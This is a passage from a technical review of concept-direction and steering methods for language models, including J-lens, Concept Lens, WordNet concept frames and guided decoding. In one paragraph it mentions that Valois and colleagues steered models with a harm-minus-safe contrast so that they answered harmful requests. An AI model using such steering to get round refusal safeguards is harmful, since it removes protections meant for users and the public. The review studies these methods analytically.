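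A second version measures length by ‖Cδᵢ‖, where C is a matrix with one row u(y) − u₀ for each token in the vocabulary. If δᵢ comes from the last layer, Cδᵢ lists how much adding δᵢ would change each token's logit relative to the average token. Dividing δᵢ by this length thus gives equal weight to pairs whose differences affect the model's predictions equally. For 1,000 pairs in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the required matrix multiplication takes about as many operations as running the model on 20 tokens.

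In practice, both versions of SAND gave directions very close to difference in means in Llama 2, particularly from the middle layers on, even with only six question-and-answer examples. Nguyen and Leng suspect this is because hidden states lie in a narrow cone. They also found that C stretches most directions by similar amounts, which explains why the two versions gave similar directions.

SAND's measured advantage is over principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, SAND's direction identified the true answer 62.3 percent of the time on average across three sizes of Llama 2, compared with 60.7 percent for PCA's. When Nguyen and Leng added the male-to-female direction to the last layer, SAND's version raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and PCA's lowered them. But a principal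 component has no inherent sign, so PCA may have failed only because its vector pointed the wrong way. SAND gives nearly the same direction as difference in means, so the work is more useful for justifying that older method than for replacing it.

### What an average over contexts loses

All three methods reduce many contexts to one vector. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how much a word's hidden state varies between contexts in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into five others that drew attention to things such as the feelings the word evokes or a typical situation involving it. They then recorded how far and in which direction each word's hidden state moved from its neutral position.

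Hu and colleagues found that no common direction accounted for much of the movement. In every model they tested, the leading direction explained 7 to 15 percent of the variance. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. They conclude that a single steering vector is a useful approximation but discards meaningful structure.

A contrast such as woman − man stays the same if a sentence about feelings shifts the hidden states of both words by the same vector. If it shifts them differently, a direction estimated from one kind of sentence will fit another less well. Hu and colleagues did not measure this for gender, but their results are a reason to collect prompts from the kind of text one intends to steer.

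### The J-lens: carrying token vectors back to earlier layers

The unembedding vectors provide a direction for every token, but only at the last layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which carries those directions back to earlier layers. It requires no examples of any concept.

A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector alter another. Here it relates a hidden state at a middle layer to the final hidden states at the same position and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text, which gives one matrix J for each layer. If someone adds a small vector δ to the middle hidden state, the final state changes by about Jδ on average, and the logit of token y changes by

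u(y)·Jδ = (Jᵀu(y))·δ.

Ignoring a rescaling step before the logits, the logit for token y therefore rises fastest when δ points along Jᵀu(y), so this is the direction for y at the middle layer.

Suppose the later layers on average copy the second entry of a middle hidden state into the first entry of the final one. If "yellow" has the unembedding vector (1, 0), its J-lens direction at the middle layer is (0, 1). An older technique, the logit lens, applies unembedding vectors to middle layers unchanged, so it would use (1, 0) for "yellow" and read the wrong entry. In the last few layers, the two techniques give nearly the same results.

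Multiplying by Jᵀ is linear, so a single multiplication also converts a combination of vectors, such as the contrast u(woman) − u(man) or an average over a word list, into a middle-layer direction.

To test whether the directions affect a model's output, Gurnee and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model answered "Soccer". When they removed the component of its hidden states along the J-lens direction for "Soccer" and added an equal amount along the direction for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most probable answers 88 percent of the time.

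They also compared the J-lens with a more conventional concept vector, which they built by recording the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" a given concept and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 J-lens directions accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of such a vector. When they repeated the swaps with this small part, scaled up to the usual size, the new word reached the top five in 59 percent of trials. With the rest of the vector, scaled the same way, it did so in only 5 percent. Much of a vector made by averaging hidden states therefore seems to have little to do with the word the model will say.

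The J-lens is well suited to concepts a model is ready to put into words, but a low score on it is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage set in the past and asked it only for the next word. Claude's answer fitted the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the top J-lens tokens. It did appear when they asked when the events took place. Similarly, a model could pick the right pronoun even though its hidden states have no strong component along the J-lens direction for "female".

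The J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they reflect the token the model is about to output. The basic J-lens also gives only one direction per token, so it has none for a phrase like "black hole", which is the limitation that led to frames.

### Concept Lens: one vector for a whole phrase

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, get around this by letting the model combine the tokens itself. Their method, Concept Lens, uses a short carrier text that asks the model to keep a concept in mind, names the concept, and then adds an unrelated fact: "The capital of France is Paris." The hidden states come from the words of that fact. By then the model has processed the complete phrase, in order, so "black hole" and "hole black" can leave different traces. For a phrase C, the concept vector is

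v_C = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ),

where t runs over selected positions in the sentence about Paris. Subtracting the background μₜ for each position removes what the hidden states contain whatever the concept is. The weights αₜ add up to one, and Gong and colleagues set them by using single-token concepts, for which the J-lens supplies a direction to aim at. To move the vector to another layer, they look for one that has the same effect on the final hidden state according to the two layers' Jacobians, with a penalty on very long solutions.

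Subtracting v_man from v_woman gives a contrast. The background terms cancel, leaving the difference between two prompts that are identical except for one word. This removes incidental differences between sets of sentences, but the result depends on a single word pair and a single context.

Phrases have no known correct vector to compare against, so Gong and colleagues ran their test on words that have one. They chose 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and fed each one in as two tokens, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". Then they checked whether the resulting vector was closer to the J-lens direction for "airport" than to the directions for the other 499 words.

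| Vector built from the two pieces | Words recovered, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 98.0–99.8% |
| First piece only | 29.0–58.2% |
| Average of both pieces | 23.4–66.8% |
| Random vector | 0.0–0.4% |

The baselines did not include frames. Frames would probably do badly on this task, because the frame correlation with a one-token word uses only the first column, so "air" alone would determine the ranking of all 500 candidates. That ranking would resemble the first-piece baseline, apart from the whitening.

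The test favours Concept Lens in some respects. A word that all five models store as a single token is likely to be common, and it probably also appeared split into several tokens in their training data. Most of the 499 alternatives were unrelated to the right answer, so the test provides little evidence of whether Concept Lens can distinguish words with similar meanings, such as "jail" and "prison".

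Changing a model's answer is harder than identifying a word. In another experiment, a prompt described a black hole indirectly and asked for something connected with it. The correct answer was "event horizon". Gong and colleagues removed the vector for the implied concept from the hidden states and added the vector for a different one. In 59 percent of trials with Llama 3.3 70B, the answer matching the new concept entered the ten most probable answers and the old answer dropped out. This happened in 16 percent of trials with Qwen3.6-27B, although the method had recovered 99.4 percent of the split words in that model. Random directions of the same size succeeded in under 2 percent of trials.

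Concept Lens can also search for an unknown concept in a hidden state, but this search is its weakest part. The search ranked the right phrase in its top ten for only 23 to 47 percent of prompts when it used the J-lens as its basis. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the list of candidates, the figure rose to between 80 and 99 percent. Someone building a concept for steering already knows the concept's name and can skip the search.

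### Concepts built in during training

All of these methods search for concept directions in models that were not trained to have them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses a list of named concepts in its computation. The model generates text by filling in masked tokens, but its last step still converts hidden states into logits.

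Before training, they labelled over a trillion tokens of text with concepts. Their pipeline, Atlas, first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label the text passage by passage.

Between the main network and the output, the model has a module that expresses the hidden state as a sum of concept embeddings and a remainder. In simplified form, the logit of token y is

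Σᵢ cᵢ (u(y)·eᵢ) + u(y)·r,

where eᵢ is the embedding of concept i, cᵢ is how active the concept is, and r is whatever the named concepts leave out. Each concept's direct contribution to a logit is exact, with no need to estimate it afterwards. This closes part of the gap between controlling and explaining a model, because the direction one edits is a direction the model computes with.

The formula also shows why steering strength needs a separate calibration for each concept. Raising cᵢ by α changes the log-odds between tokens y and z by α(u(y) − u(z))·eᵢ. Suppose one unit of "female" adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "queen" over "king", while one unit of "formal" adds 2 to the log-odds of "purchase" over "buy". A shift of 2 then takes four units of "female" but only one of "formal". Four units of "formal" would add 8, multiplying the odds of "purchase" over "buy" by almost 3,000. Calibration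 therefore requires measuring how strongly each concept affects the output and setting α accordingly. The calculation covers only the next token, because steered text also changes the input to later steps.

The module takes up 4 percent of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of the benchmark average of similar open models that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. To separate them, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module at many sizes. They found that the module reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

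The approach does not work on existing models, and its list of concepts is fixed once training ends. The remainder r can also contain information about a concept, so the output may still depend on gender after "female" is set to zero.

### Labels, cost and coverage

| Method | What someone must supply | Main computation | Access needed | Multi-token concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Two labelled sets of prompts | One run per prompt, often a search over layers | Hidden states | Yes |
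| Weighted mean difference | Unlabelled prompts and two lists of answer words | One run per prompt | Hidden states and output probabilities | Only if the next token can name each side |
| SAND | Pairs of contrasting prompts | One run per prompt, plus one matrix multiplication for the second version | Hidden states; also unembedding vectors for the second version | Yes |
| J-lens | About 1,000 ordinary texts | Jacobians, once per model | Full weights | No |
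| Concept Lens | The concept's name | One short text per concept, after preparing the J-lens | Full weights | Yes |
| Built-in embeddings | Concept labels for the training text | Training a model | Control of training | Yes, if the concept is on the list |

None of these methods works through an ordinary chat service, which returns text but not hidden states. Computing an average requires only the hidden states, but the J-lens also needs gradients through the later layers, so in practice it requires the weights.

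Valois and colleagues assumed that using hidden states takes a lot of compute, but this depends on the method and the number of concepts. Running 1,600 short prompts for gender alone takes very little. Using as many prompts for each of the more than 100,000 concepts that Valois and colleagues took from WordNet would mean over 160 million runs, and someone would have to write or find the sentences. Concept Lens would need one short text for each word or phrase. Its calibration took 0.1 hours on one A100 graphics processor for all 52 layers that Gong and colleagues used in Qwen3.6-27B, not counting the J-lens. They estimate that Oracle Lens, an alternative that trains additional models to translate between hidden states and phrases, takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours for a single layer.

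## Checking that a concept means what its label says

Averaging always produces a vector, even from unrelated words, and the vector's label is only the name of the original word list. Valois and colleagues ran three tests on their frames in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 before using them to steer text. The results all favoured frames, but none shows that a concept frame represents the concept it is labelled with.

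### Independent columns

A word counts as a frame only if its matrix has independent columns. Valois and colleagues computed the rank, or number of independent columns, of the matrix for each lemma in the Open Multilingual WordNet. Matrices for lemmas of up to three or four tokens nearly always had full rank. They set aside longer entries, which are mostly compounds and expressions, and concluded that 99.8 percent of words qualify as frames.

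Almost any set of vectors would pass this test. Three vectors span at most three dimensions. A fourth vector, drawn at random from the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, has on average 3/4,096 of its squared length inside that span, or less than 0.1%. It would fail the test only if it lay entirely inside the span. Four random tokens would therefore pass, as would the tokens of a real word in the wrong order or the random vectors of an untrained model. The result isn't evidence for or against the idea that models represent words as ordered frames.

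In practice, a lemma is most likely to fail by containing the same token twice. This may be why rank fell quickly beyond five tokens in Phi 3. A tokenizer that cuts words into very short pieces would repeat pieces more often at any given length. Valois and colleagues suggest that the cause was Phi 3's high proportion of long lemmas, but they had already sorted the lemmas by length.

### A word's correlation with its own average

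The second test checks whether WordNet's groupings match the model's representations. For every synset, Valois and colleagues projected the frame of each of its words onto the synset's concept frame. These projections were positive, while those of random frames were close to zero in all the models.

Each word, however, had helped to form the average it was compared with, and the random frames had not. To see how much this matters, take n unit vectors w₁, …, wₙ that point in random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. Any two of them are nearly perpendicular, so their inner products are close to zero. If s is their sum, then

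w₁·s = w₁·w₁ + w₁·w₂ + … + w₁·wₙ ≈ 1

‖s‖² = Σᵢ wᵢ·wᵢ + Σ_{i≠j} wᵢ·wⱼ ≈ n.

The cosine between w₁ and the sum is therefore about 1/√n, and the mean points the same way as the sum. With four vectors the cosine is about 0.5, even though the four have nothing in common. A fifth random vector, left out of the mean, would have a cosine with it of about zero, give or take 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. In a synset with only one word, the word and concept vectors are the same, so the cosine is 1.

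Frames behave in the same way. If n words have equally many tokens and all the token vectors are random, each column of their sum has a length of about √n. Once the columns are scaled to length one, every word has a frame correlation of about 1/√n. The longest word in a list can have a higher correlation, because it may be the only one with tokens in the last columns. In a list of three one-token words and one four-token word, the four-token word's correlation is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 0.88.

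If all the words in WordNet had been shuffled into meaningless groups, the words would still have had positive projections and the random frames none. The real synsets may well have done better than shuffled ones, but the published distributions can't show whether they did, because they pool synsets of all sizes and the expected value depends on size.

### Words that share a suffix

The third test concerns tokens that appear in many words. Valois and colleagues took the synsets containing lemmas with the tokens "ism", "ment" or "ship" and compared representing the words as frames with representing them as averages of their token vectors. The frames tended to correlate more strongly with their concepts than the averages did, although some concepts correlated weakly with their own words even when the words were represented as frames. They conclude that frames represent concepts better than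 vectors do.

This test also scored words against concepts that they had helped to build. With random tokens and words with the same number of tokens, both methods give a score of 1/√n for a concept built from n words, if each averaged word vector is rescaled to length one. Without rescaling, the averaging method gives a lower score for a reason unrelated to meaning. The average of two perpendicular unit vectors has a length of 0.71, so for four two-token words the score drops from 0.5 to 0.35. The paper does not specify the scaling.

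A high correlation between a concept and its own words is also useful only if other words score lower, and Valois and colleagues report scores only for the words that belong to the concept. Suppose a model splits "realism" into "real" and "ism", and "journalism" into "journal" and "ism". The two words share one of their two tokens, so a concept frame built from "realism" would give "journalism" a correlation of about 0.5 even if "real" and "journal" are unrelated. Averaging the tokens has the same defect. Scoring unrelated "-ism" words against each concept would show how the two methods compare.

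The three suffixes are also fairly easy cases. "Ism" usually marks a doctrine or a practice and "ship" a role or a condition, so words that share a suffix often share some meaning. Valois and colleagues explained the problem with "admit" and "adventure", which share only the letters "ad" and would have made a harder test.

### Held-out words and shuffled groups

Leaving a word out of the average before comparing it with the concept removes the built-in correlation. Park and colleagues did this with their word pairs. How much difference it makes depends on the number of words, n, and on how similar they are. If every two words in the list have a cosine of c, a word that went into the average has a cosine with it of

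√((1 + (n − 1)c)/n),

while a word held out from the same list has a cosine with the average of the others of

c·√((n − 1)/(1 + (n − 2)c)).

| Words in the list | Cosine between any two words | Word included in the average | Word held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

If the cosine between words is 0.1, a word's cosine with its concept's average is 0.57 for the four-word concept and 0.34 for the 50-word concept when the average includes that word. When the average leaves the word out, the cosines are 0.16 and 0.29, so the 50-word concept is better at recognising a new word. Scoring words against an average that includes them can therefore rank concepts in the wrong order, and it inflates the scores of small synsets most.

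Removing one entry from a multilingual synset may not fully hold out the word. "Animal" is spelled the same in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so removing only the English entry leaves two exact copies in the average. Derived words cause a milder form of this problem, because "blackness" may share a token with "black".

A positive held-out score can still be misleading, because dictionary words share features not found in the vocabulary's punctuation, code fragments and pieces from the middles of words. Subtracting the vocabulary average may leave a component that nearly every noun shares, so a held-out noun will correlate with any list of nouns. To measure this effect, one can shuffle the words among the synsets, keeping each synset's size and its mix of languages, parts of speech and token counts, and then repeat the held-out test. If real synsets score 0.16 and shuffled ones 0.10, most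 of the correlation does not depend on the particular synset.

Valois and colleagues report only one control, random frames. They describe no test with held-out words or shuffled synsets. Either test would have taken little compute, because building a frame from unembedding vectors does not involve running the model.

Hu and colleagues used both kinds of control in their study of how context moves words. To test whether the pattern of movement in one model predicts the pattern in another, they built their predictions from four fifths of the words and tested them on the remaining fifth. When they compared the geometry of two models, they also shuffled the data 200 times and counted only the similarity above a high threshold set using the shuffled scores.

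The same method would work for a concept frame. If the real synset beats all 200 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, which is adequate for one concept chosen in advance. Someone who screened all 100,000-plus concept frames this way should expect about 500 meaningless ones to do equally well by luck, so they would need more shuffles and a stricter threshold.

### Looking up the sense

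A concept can pass all of these tests and still be the wrong one. For example, the words for the colour black belong together, and a frame built from them might predict held-out colour words very well, but it would not be a frame for Black people.

For their experiments on race, Valois and colleagues used the contrast black.n.01 − white.n.01. The two labels look like a matching pair, but the dictionary entries behind them do not match. Wordplays' *Definition of white*, which takes its noun entries from WordNet 3.0, has "a member of the Caucasoid race" as the first sense and the colour as the second. HyperDic's *white* gives the same order. For the other word, HyperDic's *black* puts the colour first and the person only fifth. The synsets contain these words, among others:

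| Synset | Meaning | English words | Spanish words |
|---|---|---|---|
| black.n.01 | colour | black, blackness, inkiness | negro, negror, negrura |
| black.n.05 | person | Black, African-American, Negro, Negroid | afroamericano, negra, negro |
| white.n.01 | person | White, White person, Caucasian | blanco, caucásico, persona blanca |
| white.n.02 | colour | white, whiteness | blanco, blancura |

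HyperDic uses WordNet 3.1, but Valois and colleagues do not name their version. Some newer editions list "White" and "white" separately, which could change what white.n.01 refers to. Printing the two definitions takes a line or two of code and would show which meanings apply in a given installation.

If they used the numbering above, the "race" contrast subtracts a group of people from a colour, so it partly measures the difference between colours and people. A text could move toward the "black" side by mentioning ink or darkness, or toward the "white" side by mentioning people of any kind, since "White person" contributes a token for "person".

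The contrast would still have some racial content. A token has one vector for all its senses, so the vector for "black" includes the racial meaning even when the word is in a list of colours. The Spanish words "negro" and "blanco" are also used for both colour and race. A score on the contrast is therefore ambiguous, but still relevant to race.

Replacing black.n.01 with black.n.05 would compare people with people. But the list for Black people includes "Negro" and "Negroid", which are dated and often offensive, so the direction would partly separate old or hostile language from neutral language. A hand-written list would be safer. The pure colour contrast, black.n.01 − white.n.02, would be useful for comparison. If a set of texts scored about the same on it as on the racial contrast, the scores would be poor evidence of anything about race.

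The contrast that Valois and colleagues used to make models answer harmful requests, harm.v.01 − safe.n.01, has a similar fault. In WordNet, safe.n.01 means a strongbox, though they describe the contrast as maximising harmful concepts while minimising safety ones. This may matter little in English, where the noun and the adjective share a token, but in other languages the synset contributes words such as the Spanish "caja fuerte", which have little to do with harmlessness. The contrast also sets a verb against a noun, so it may favour verbs regardless of their meaning.

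Valois and colleagues attribute some of the low correlations in the suffix test to mismatches between WordNet and the model. That is a reasonable caution about the dictionary as a whole, but it does not address errors from choosing the wrong entry. A model that matched WordNet better would more faithfully represent the wrong senses, such as the colour black and the strongbox, without correcting the choice of entry.

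### How far WordNet matches the models

The evidence that WordNet's structure matches the models' vectors comes mostly from large categories. Park and colleagues, like Nava and Wyart, found a hierarchy in Gemma's unembedding vectors. This supports using WordNet for a concept such as "animal", but is much weaker support for using it for a synset with three or four synonyms.

Valois and colleagues also cite two papers by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, one on a model for lexical tasks based on WordNet and one on how well language models learn taxonomies. A model that succeeds at such tasks can use the relations in its output, but its unembedding vectors may not be arranged according to those relations.

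### An order for the checks

The check that takes the least effort comes first. Lee and colleagues warn that evidence for linear representations in one model does not guarantee that a model with different training data or architecture also has them, so every check after the first has to be repeated for each model.

1. **Sense.** Print each synset's definition and its full word list, translations included. The two sides of a contrast should be the same kind of thing, such as two groups of people or two colours.
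2. **Held-out words.** Rebuild the concept without each word in turn, also removing copies of that word in other languages and words that share its tokens. Score words from unrelated synsets as well, including some with the same suffixes.
3. **Random grouping.** Repeat the held-out test on shuffled lists with the same sizes, languages, parts of speech and token counts, and keep the concept only if the real list does clearly better.
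4. **A second word list.** Build the concept again from entirely different words and compare the two directions. If any two words have a cosine of c, whether from the same list or not, two lists of n words give directions with a cosine of nc/(1 + (n − 1)c). For c = 0.1, that is 0.31 with four words in each list and 0.85 with 50, so two small lists may disagree even when both are sound. The second list should also differ in its incidental features, for example by using adjectives where the first used nouns. A direction for "singular noun" would pass the held-out test on a list of female singular nouns, and would fail to reappear in a list of female adjectives.

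## Choosing each token by its fit with the concept

A concept frame that passes these checks can guide generation, through a rule that Valois and colleagues apply once for every new token.

### One step of the algorithm

To generate one token with a concept frame S of width m:

1. Take the k tokens with the highest probabilities after the text so far.
2. Append each of them to the text separately, which gives k extended texts.
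3. Run the model on each extended text, and place the last layer's hidden states at the final m positions side by side, in order, as the columns of a matrix H.
4. Compute the frame correlation between S and each H.
5. Keep the extended text with the highest correlation and drop the others.
6. Repeat until the text reaches the desired length or the chosen token ends it.

The rule involves no randomness, so the same prompt, concept and k always give the same text. With k = 1, the rule is greedy decoding.

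Every candidate needs its own forward pass (one run of the model). Models normally store their intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each pass processes only one new token. The winning candidate's pass also supplies the probabilities for the next step. The method therefore takes k passes per generated token where greedy decoding takes one, or 600 passes instead of 200 for a 200-token answer with k = 3. A graphics processor can run the candidates in parallel, so the waiting time grows less than the amount of computation. For a four-column frame in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation takes about 16,000 multiplications per candidate if one multiplies S by M in advance, while the forward pass takes billions.

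### What the score measures

The rule scores each candidate token using the hidden state after the model has read it. The model uses its last-layer hidden state to predict the next token, so this state mostly reflects what may follow the candidate. The rule therefore favours tokens that lead up to words for the concept, even if those tokens don't express the concept themselves. For example, suppose the concept is "female" and the candidates after "The" are "woman" and "pregnant". The rule may well choose "pregnant", because the next word is very likely to be "woman", whereas the word after "woman" is more likely to be a verb.

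One could instead compare the concept with each candidate's own unembedding vector. That would reward "woman" directly and require no extra passes, but it would ignore the context.

The published formula also has a consequence that Valois and colleagues do not discuss. In these models a token cannot affect the hidden states at earlier positions, so the k matrices are identical except in their last column. With a frame of width two and the text "I like", the scores are, up to a constant factor,

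beef: s₁ᵀMh(like) + s₂ᵀMh(beef)

fruits: s₁ᵀMh(like) + s₂ᵀMh(fruits),

where h(like) is the hidden state at "like", and h(beef) and h(fruits) are the states at the appended candidates. The first term is the same for both, so only s₂ decides. However wide the frame is, only its last column ever affects a choice.

This is unfortunate, because the last column comes mainly from the longest words in the list. With the earlier list of "woman", "queen" and "princess", guiding text toward the concept would mean choosing tokens by their fit with "cess". Steering with a frame then differs from steering with a single vector only in which vector is in the last column. The earlier columns still affect the correlation when someone uses it to measure a finished text.

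There are at least two ways around this, neither of which Valois and colleagues tested. One is to compare the newest hidden state with the first column, to which every word contributes. Another is to choose m tokens at a time, so that the candidates differ in all m columns, but with k = 3 and m = 4 this means comparing 81 continuations.

Another difficulty is that the frame correlation puts the whitening matrix M between the two vectors, while Valois and colleagues justify their score by analogy with the logit, which is the plain inner product u(y)·h(x). M was designed for comparing unembedding vectors with each other. If M has the diagonal entries 1/4 and 1, and the concept vector is (2, 1), a candidate with the hidden state (1, 0) scores 2 by the plain inner product and 0.5 with M. A candidate with the state (0, 1.5) scores 1.5 either way, so M reverses the choice. Rewriting a model's vectors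 without changing its logits preserves the plain product but not the score with M, so two versions of a model that generate identical text unguided could choose different words under guidance.

### Candidate count and weight

Suppose the model assigns "beef", "football" and "fruits" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their scores for "vegetarian" are −0.2, 0.05 and 0.4. With k = 1, the rule picks "beef" because it is the only candidate. With k = 2, it picks "football", which has little to do with vegetarianism but scores higher than "beef". With k = 3, it picks "fruits".

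A weighted rule takes the probabilities into account as well. It chooses the token with the highest value of

log p(y|x) + λ·score(y),

where λ sets how much the concept counts. The table shows this sum for two values of λ.

| Candidate | Probability | Concept score | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beef | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.89 | −1.09 |
| football | 0.3 | 0.05 | −1.15 | −1.10 |
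| fruits | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.21 | −0.81 |

"Fruits" overtakes "beef" when λ exceeds log(0.5/0.2)/0.6, or about 1.53. "Football" never wins under the weighted rule, because it would need a λ of about 2.04 to overtake "beef", and by then "fruits" is well ahead of both. It wins under the top-k rule only because the shortlist happened to end with it.

A larger k steers further on average, and Valois and colleagues describe k as regulating the strength of guidance, but k only sets how many of the most probable tokens the rule considers. Among those tokens, the rule chooses by fit with the concept alone. If "beef" had a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the top-k rule would still choose "fruits" at k = 3, whereas the weighted rule would require a λ above 7.6. The top-k rule is in effect the weighted rule with an infinite λ, applied to k tokens. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 therefore switches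 guidance from off to fully on.

At a single step, the best score cannot fall as k grows, because the longer shortlist contains the shorter one. The score of a whole text can fall, however, because one different choice changes every later shortlist. Each added candidate is less probable than the one before and tends to raise the best score by less. If the candidates' scores were independent draws from one normal distribution, the expected best score would be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two candidates, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

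The weighted rule still needs a shortlist if the score requires a forward pass, because running a pass for each of 100,000 tokens would take too much compute. Valois and colleagues tested only the top-k rule, but most earlier work on guided decoding used some kind of weighting.

### Earlier scores for guiding a decoder

Early weighted decoding passed each candidate token to a separate classifier, so its cost grew with the number of candidates. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They trained a small language model to predict text given a label, such as "positive" or "negative". At each step they ran it once with each label and used Bayes' rule to turn the two sets of token probabilities into P(c|x, y), the probability that the text so far, extended by token y, belongs to the wanted class c. The main model then generated from

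p(y|x)·P(c|x, y)^ω.

Taking the logarithm gives the weighted rule, with ω as the weight and log P(c|x, y) as the score. At ω = 2, a token with a class probability of 0.9 gains a factor of nine over a token with a class probability of 0.3.

Krause and colleagues trained their guide on film reviews, which raised the probability of words like "cinematic" under both labels. Comparing the labels cancels that bias, much as subtracting one concept from another cancels what they share. Guiding the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with a model about a quarter of its size increased the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. PPLM, which repeatedly adjusts the model's hidden states using a classifier's gradients, took 3.116 seconds per token.

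*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) guides generation with a classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have an attribute. Yang and Klein trained the classifier on the beginnings of texts, labelled by whether the whole text had the attribute. During generation, they multiplied the model's probability for each of the 200 most probable tokens by the classifier's prediction. When they asked for text about space, the method wrote of a "mysterious ship" because the phrase leads easily to "Earth", which was on its list of space words, even though "ship" was not.

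In a harder test, the model had to complete the final couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets so that they had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44 percent of cases, fine-tuning in 21 percent and PPLM in none. FUDGE's average grammaticality score was 0.44, compared with 0.52 without guidance. Valois and colleagues' rule also scores the text after adding each candidate token. It requires no training, but its score reflects what is likely to come next and is not fitted to predict how the text will end.

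*A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (Pascual, Egressy et al., 2021) came closer to concept-guided decoding. It scored each token by the cosine between its word vector and a keyword's, both taken from GloVe, a separate word-embedding method. This needs neither a classifier nor extra forward passes. Negative cosines were set to zero to avoid penalising good tokens unrelated to the keyword. In the example above, this would change the score of "beef" from −0.2 to zero and raise the λ that "fruits" needs from 1.53 to 2.29.

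Pascual and colleagues also increased λ exponentially during generation until the keyword appeared, and made it infinite when there was only just enough room left for the remaining keywords. They did not let the text end before every keyword had appeared, and could then switch guidance off. It is less clear when a text has expressed a concept such as "vegetarian". In their user study, forcing the keywords into the text did not make it less fluent.

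Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, changed the unembedding vectors themselves. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces each u(y) with

u(y) + εWu(y),

where W is a matrix learned from labelled text and ε sets the strength and direction of steering. The term added to the logit, εh(x)·Wu(y), depends on both the token and the context. In GPT-2 large, W amounts to 0.2 percent of the model's parameters.

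Wang and colleagues group recent decoding methods into guided, contrastive and parallel decoding. Contrastive methods compare two sets of logits, z⁺ and z⁻, and generate from z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻). The two sets may come from a strong and a weak model, from one model with and without a document, or from different layers of one model. Parallel decoding mainly aims to speed up generation. Guided methods include reward models that score partial answers, searches that look several steps ahead, and image–text similarity scores for vision-language models. Most of them rely on a second model or a search. Valois and colleagues' rule needs neither, but it requires k passes of the main model.

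### Compared with activation steering

Activation steering at the last layer, with an added vector αv, comes to almost the same thing as weighted decoding:

(h(x) + αv)·u(y) = h(x)·u(y) + αv·u(y).

Each token's logit rises by αv·u(y), regardless of context. This is the weighted rule with λ = α and a fixed score for each token, and it applies to the whole vocabulary without extra passes.

Han and colleagues compared LM-Steer with such fixed offsets, which they call a soft blacklist. In GPT-2 large, the two reduced toxicity by similar amounts. The most toxic continuation scored 0.249 on average with LM-Steer and 0.270 with fixed offsets, while GeDi reached 0.363 on a larger GPT-2. Fixed offsets also had the lowest perplexity, at 18 against 28 for LM-Steer and 60 for GeDi. Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent text. Fixed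 offsets did worse than LM-Steer when the model had to continue negative prompts in a positive tone. LM-Steer managed this 41 percent of the time with a perplexity of 41, compared with 26 percent and a perplexity of 99 for fixed offsets.

When a vector is added at an earlier layer, the rest of the network processes it, so its effect depends on the context and also reaches later positions. But the user has to choose more settings. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) notes that researchers pick the number of layers by hand, some steering nearly all and others only a few. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) warns that the right layer and direction differ between architectures, and that changing hidden states can damage fluency or reasoning. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*,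 the direction is an estimate that varies with the extraction procedure.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) divides the computation for activation steering into one-time training, setup for each concept and overhead for each token. By this accounting, a difference-in-means vector takes the most computation at setup, then needs one addition per steered layer during generation. Concept-guided decoding with WordNet frames takes little computation at setup but k passes for every generated token. Activation steering therefore takes less computation when generating a lot of text with a few concepts, while the top-k rule may take less for a quick look at many concepts.

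| Method | What it changes | Main work for each token | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k concept guidance | Choice among k tokens | k passes instead of one | A word list |
| GeDi | Probabilities of all tokens | Two extra passes of a smaller model | A model trained on labelled text |
| FUDGE | Probabilities of 200 tokens | A classifier run on 200 candidates | A classifier trained on labelled text |
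| Keyword guidance | Scores of all tokens | Comparing stored word vectors | GloVe vectors and keywords |
| LM-Steer | Unembedding vectors | Almost none | A matrix trained on labelled text |
| Activation steering | Hidden states | One addition per steered layer | A direction, a layer and a strength |

FUDGE works with any model whose token probabilities are available. The top-k rule also requires access to hidden states, and activation steering requires changing them.

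### Loops and lost coherence

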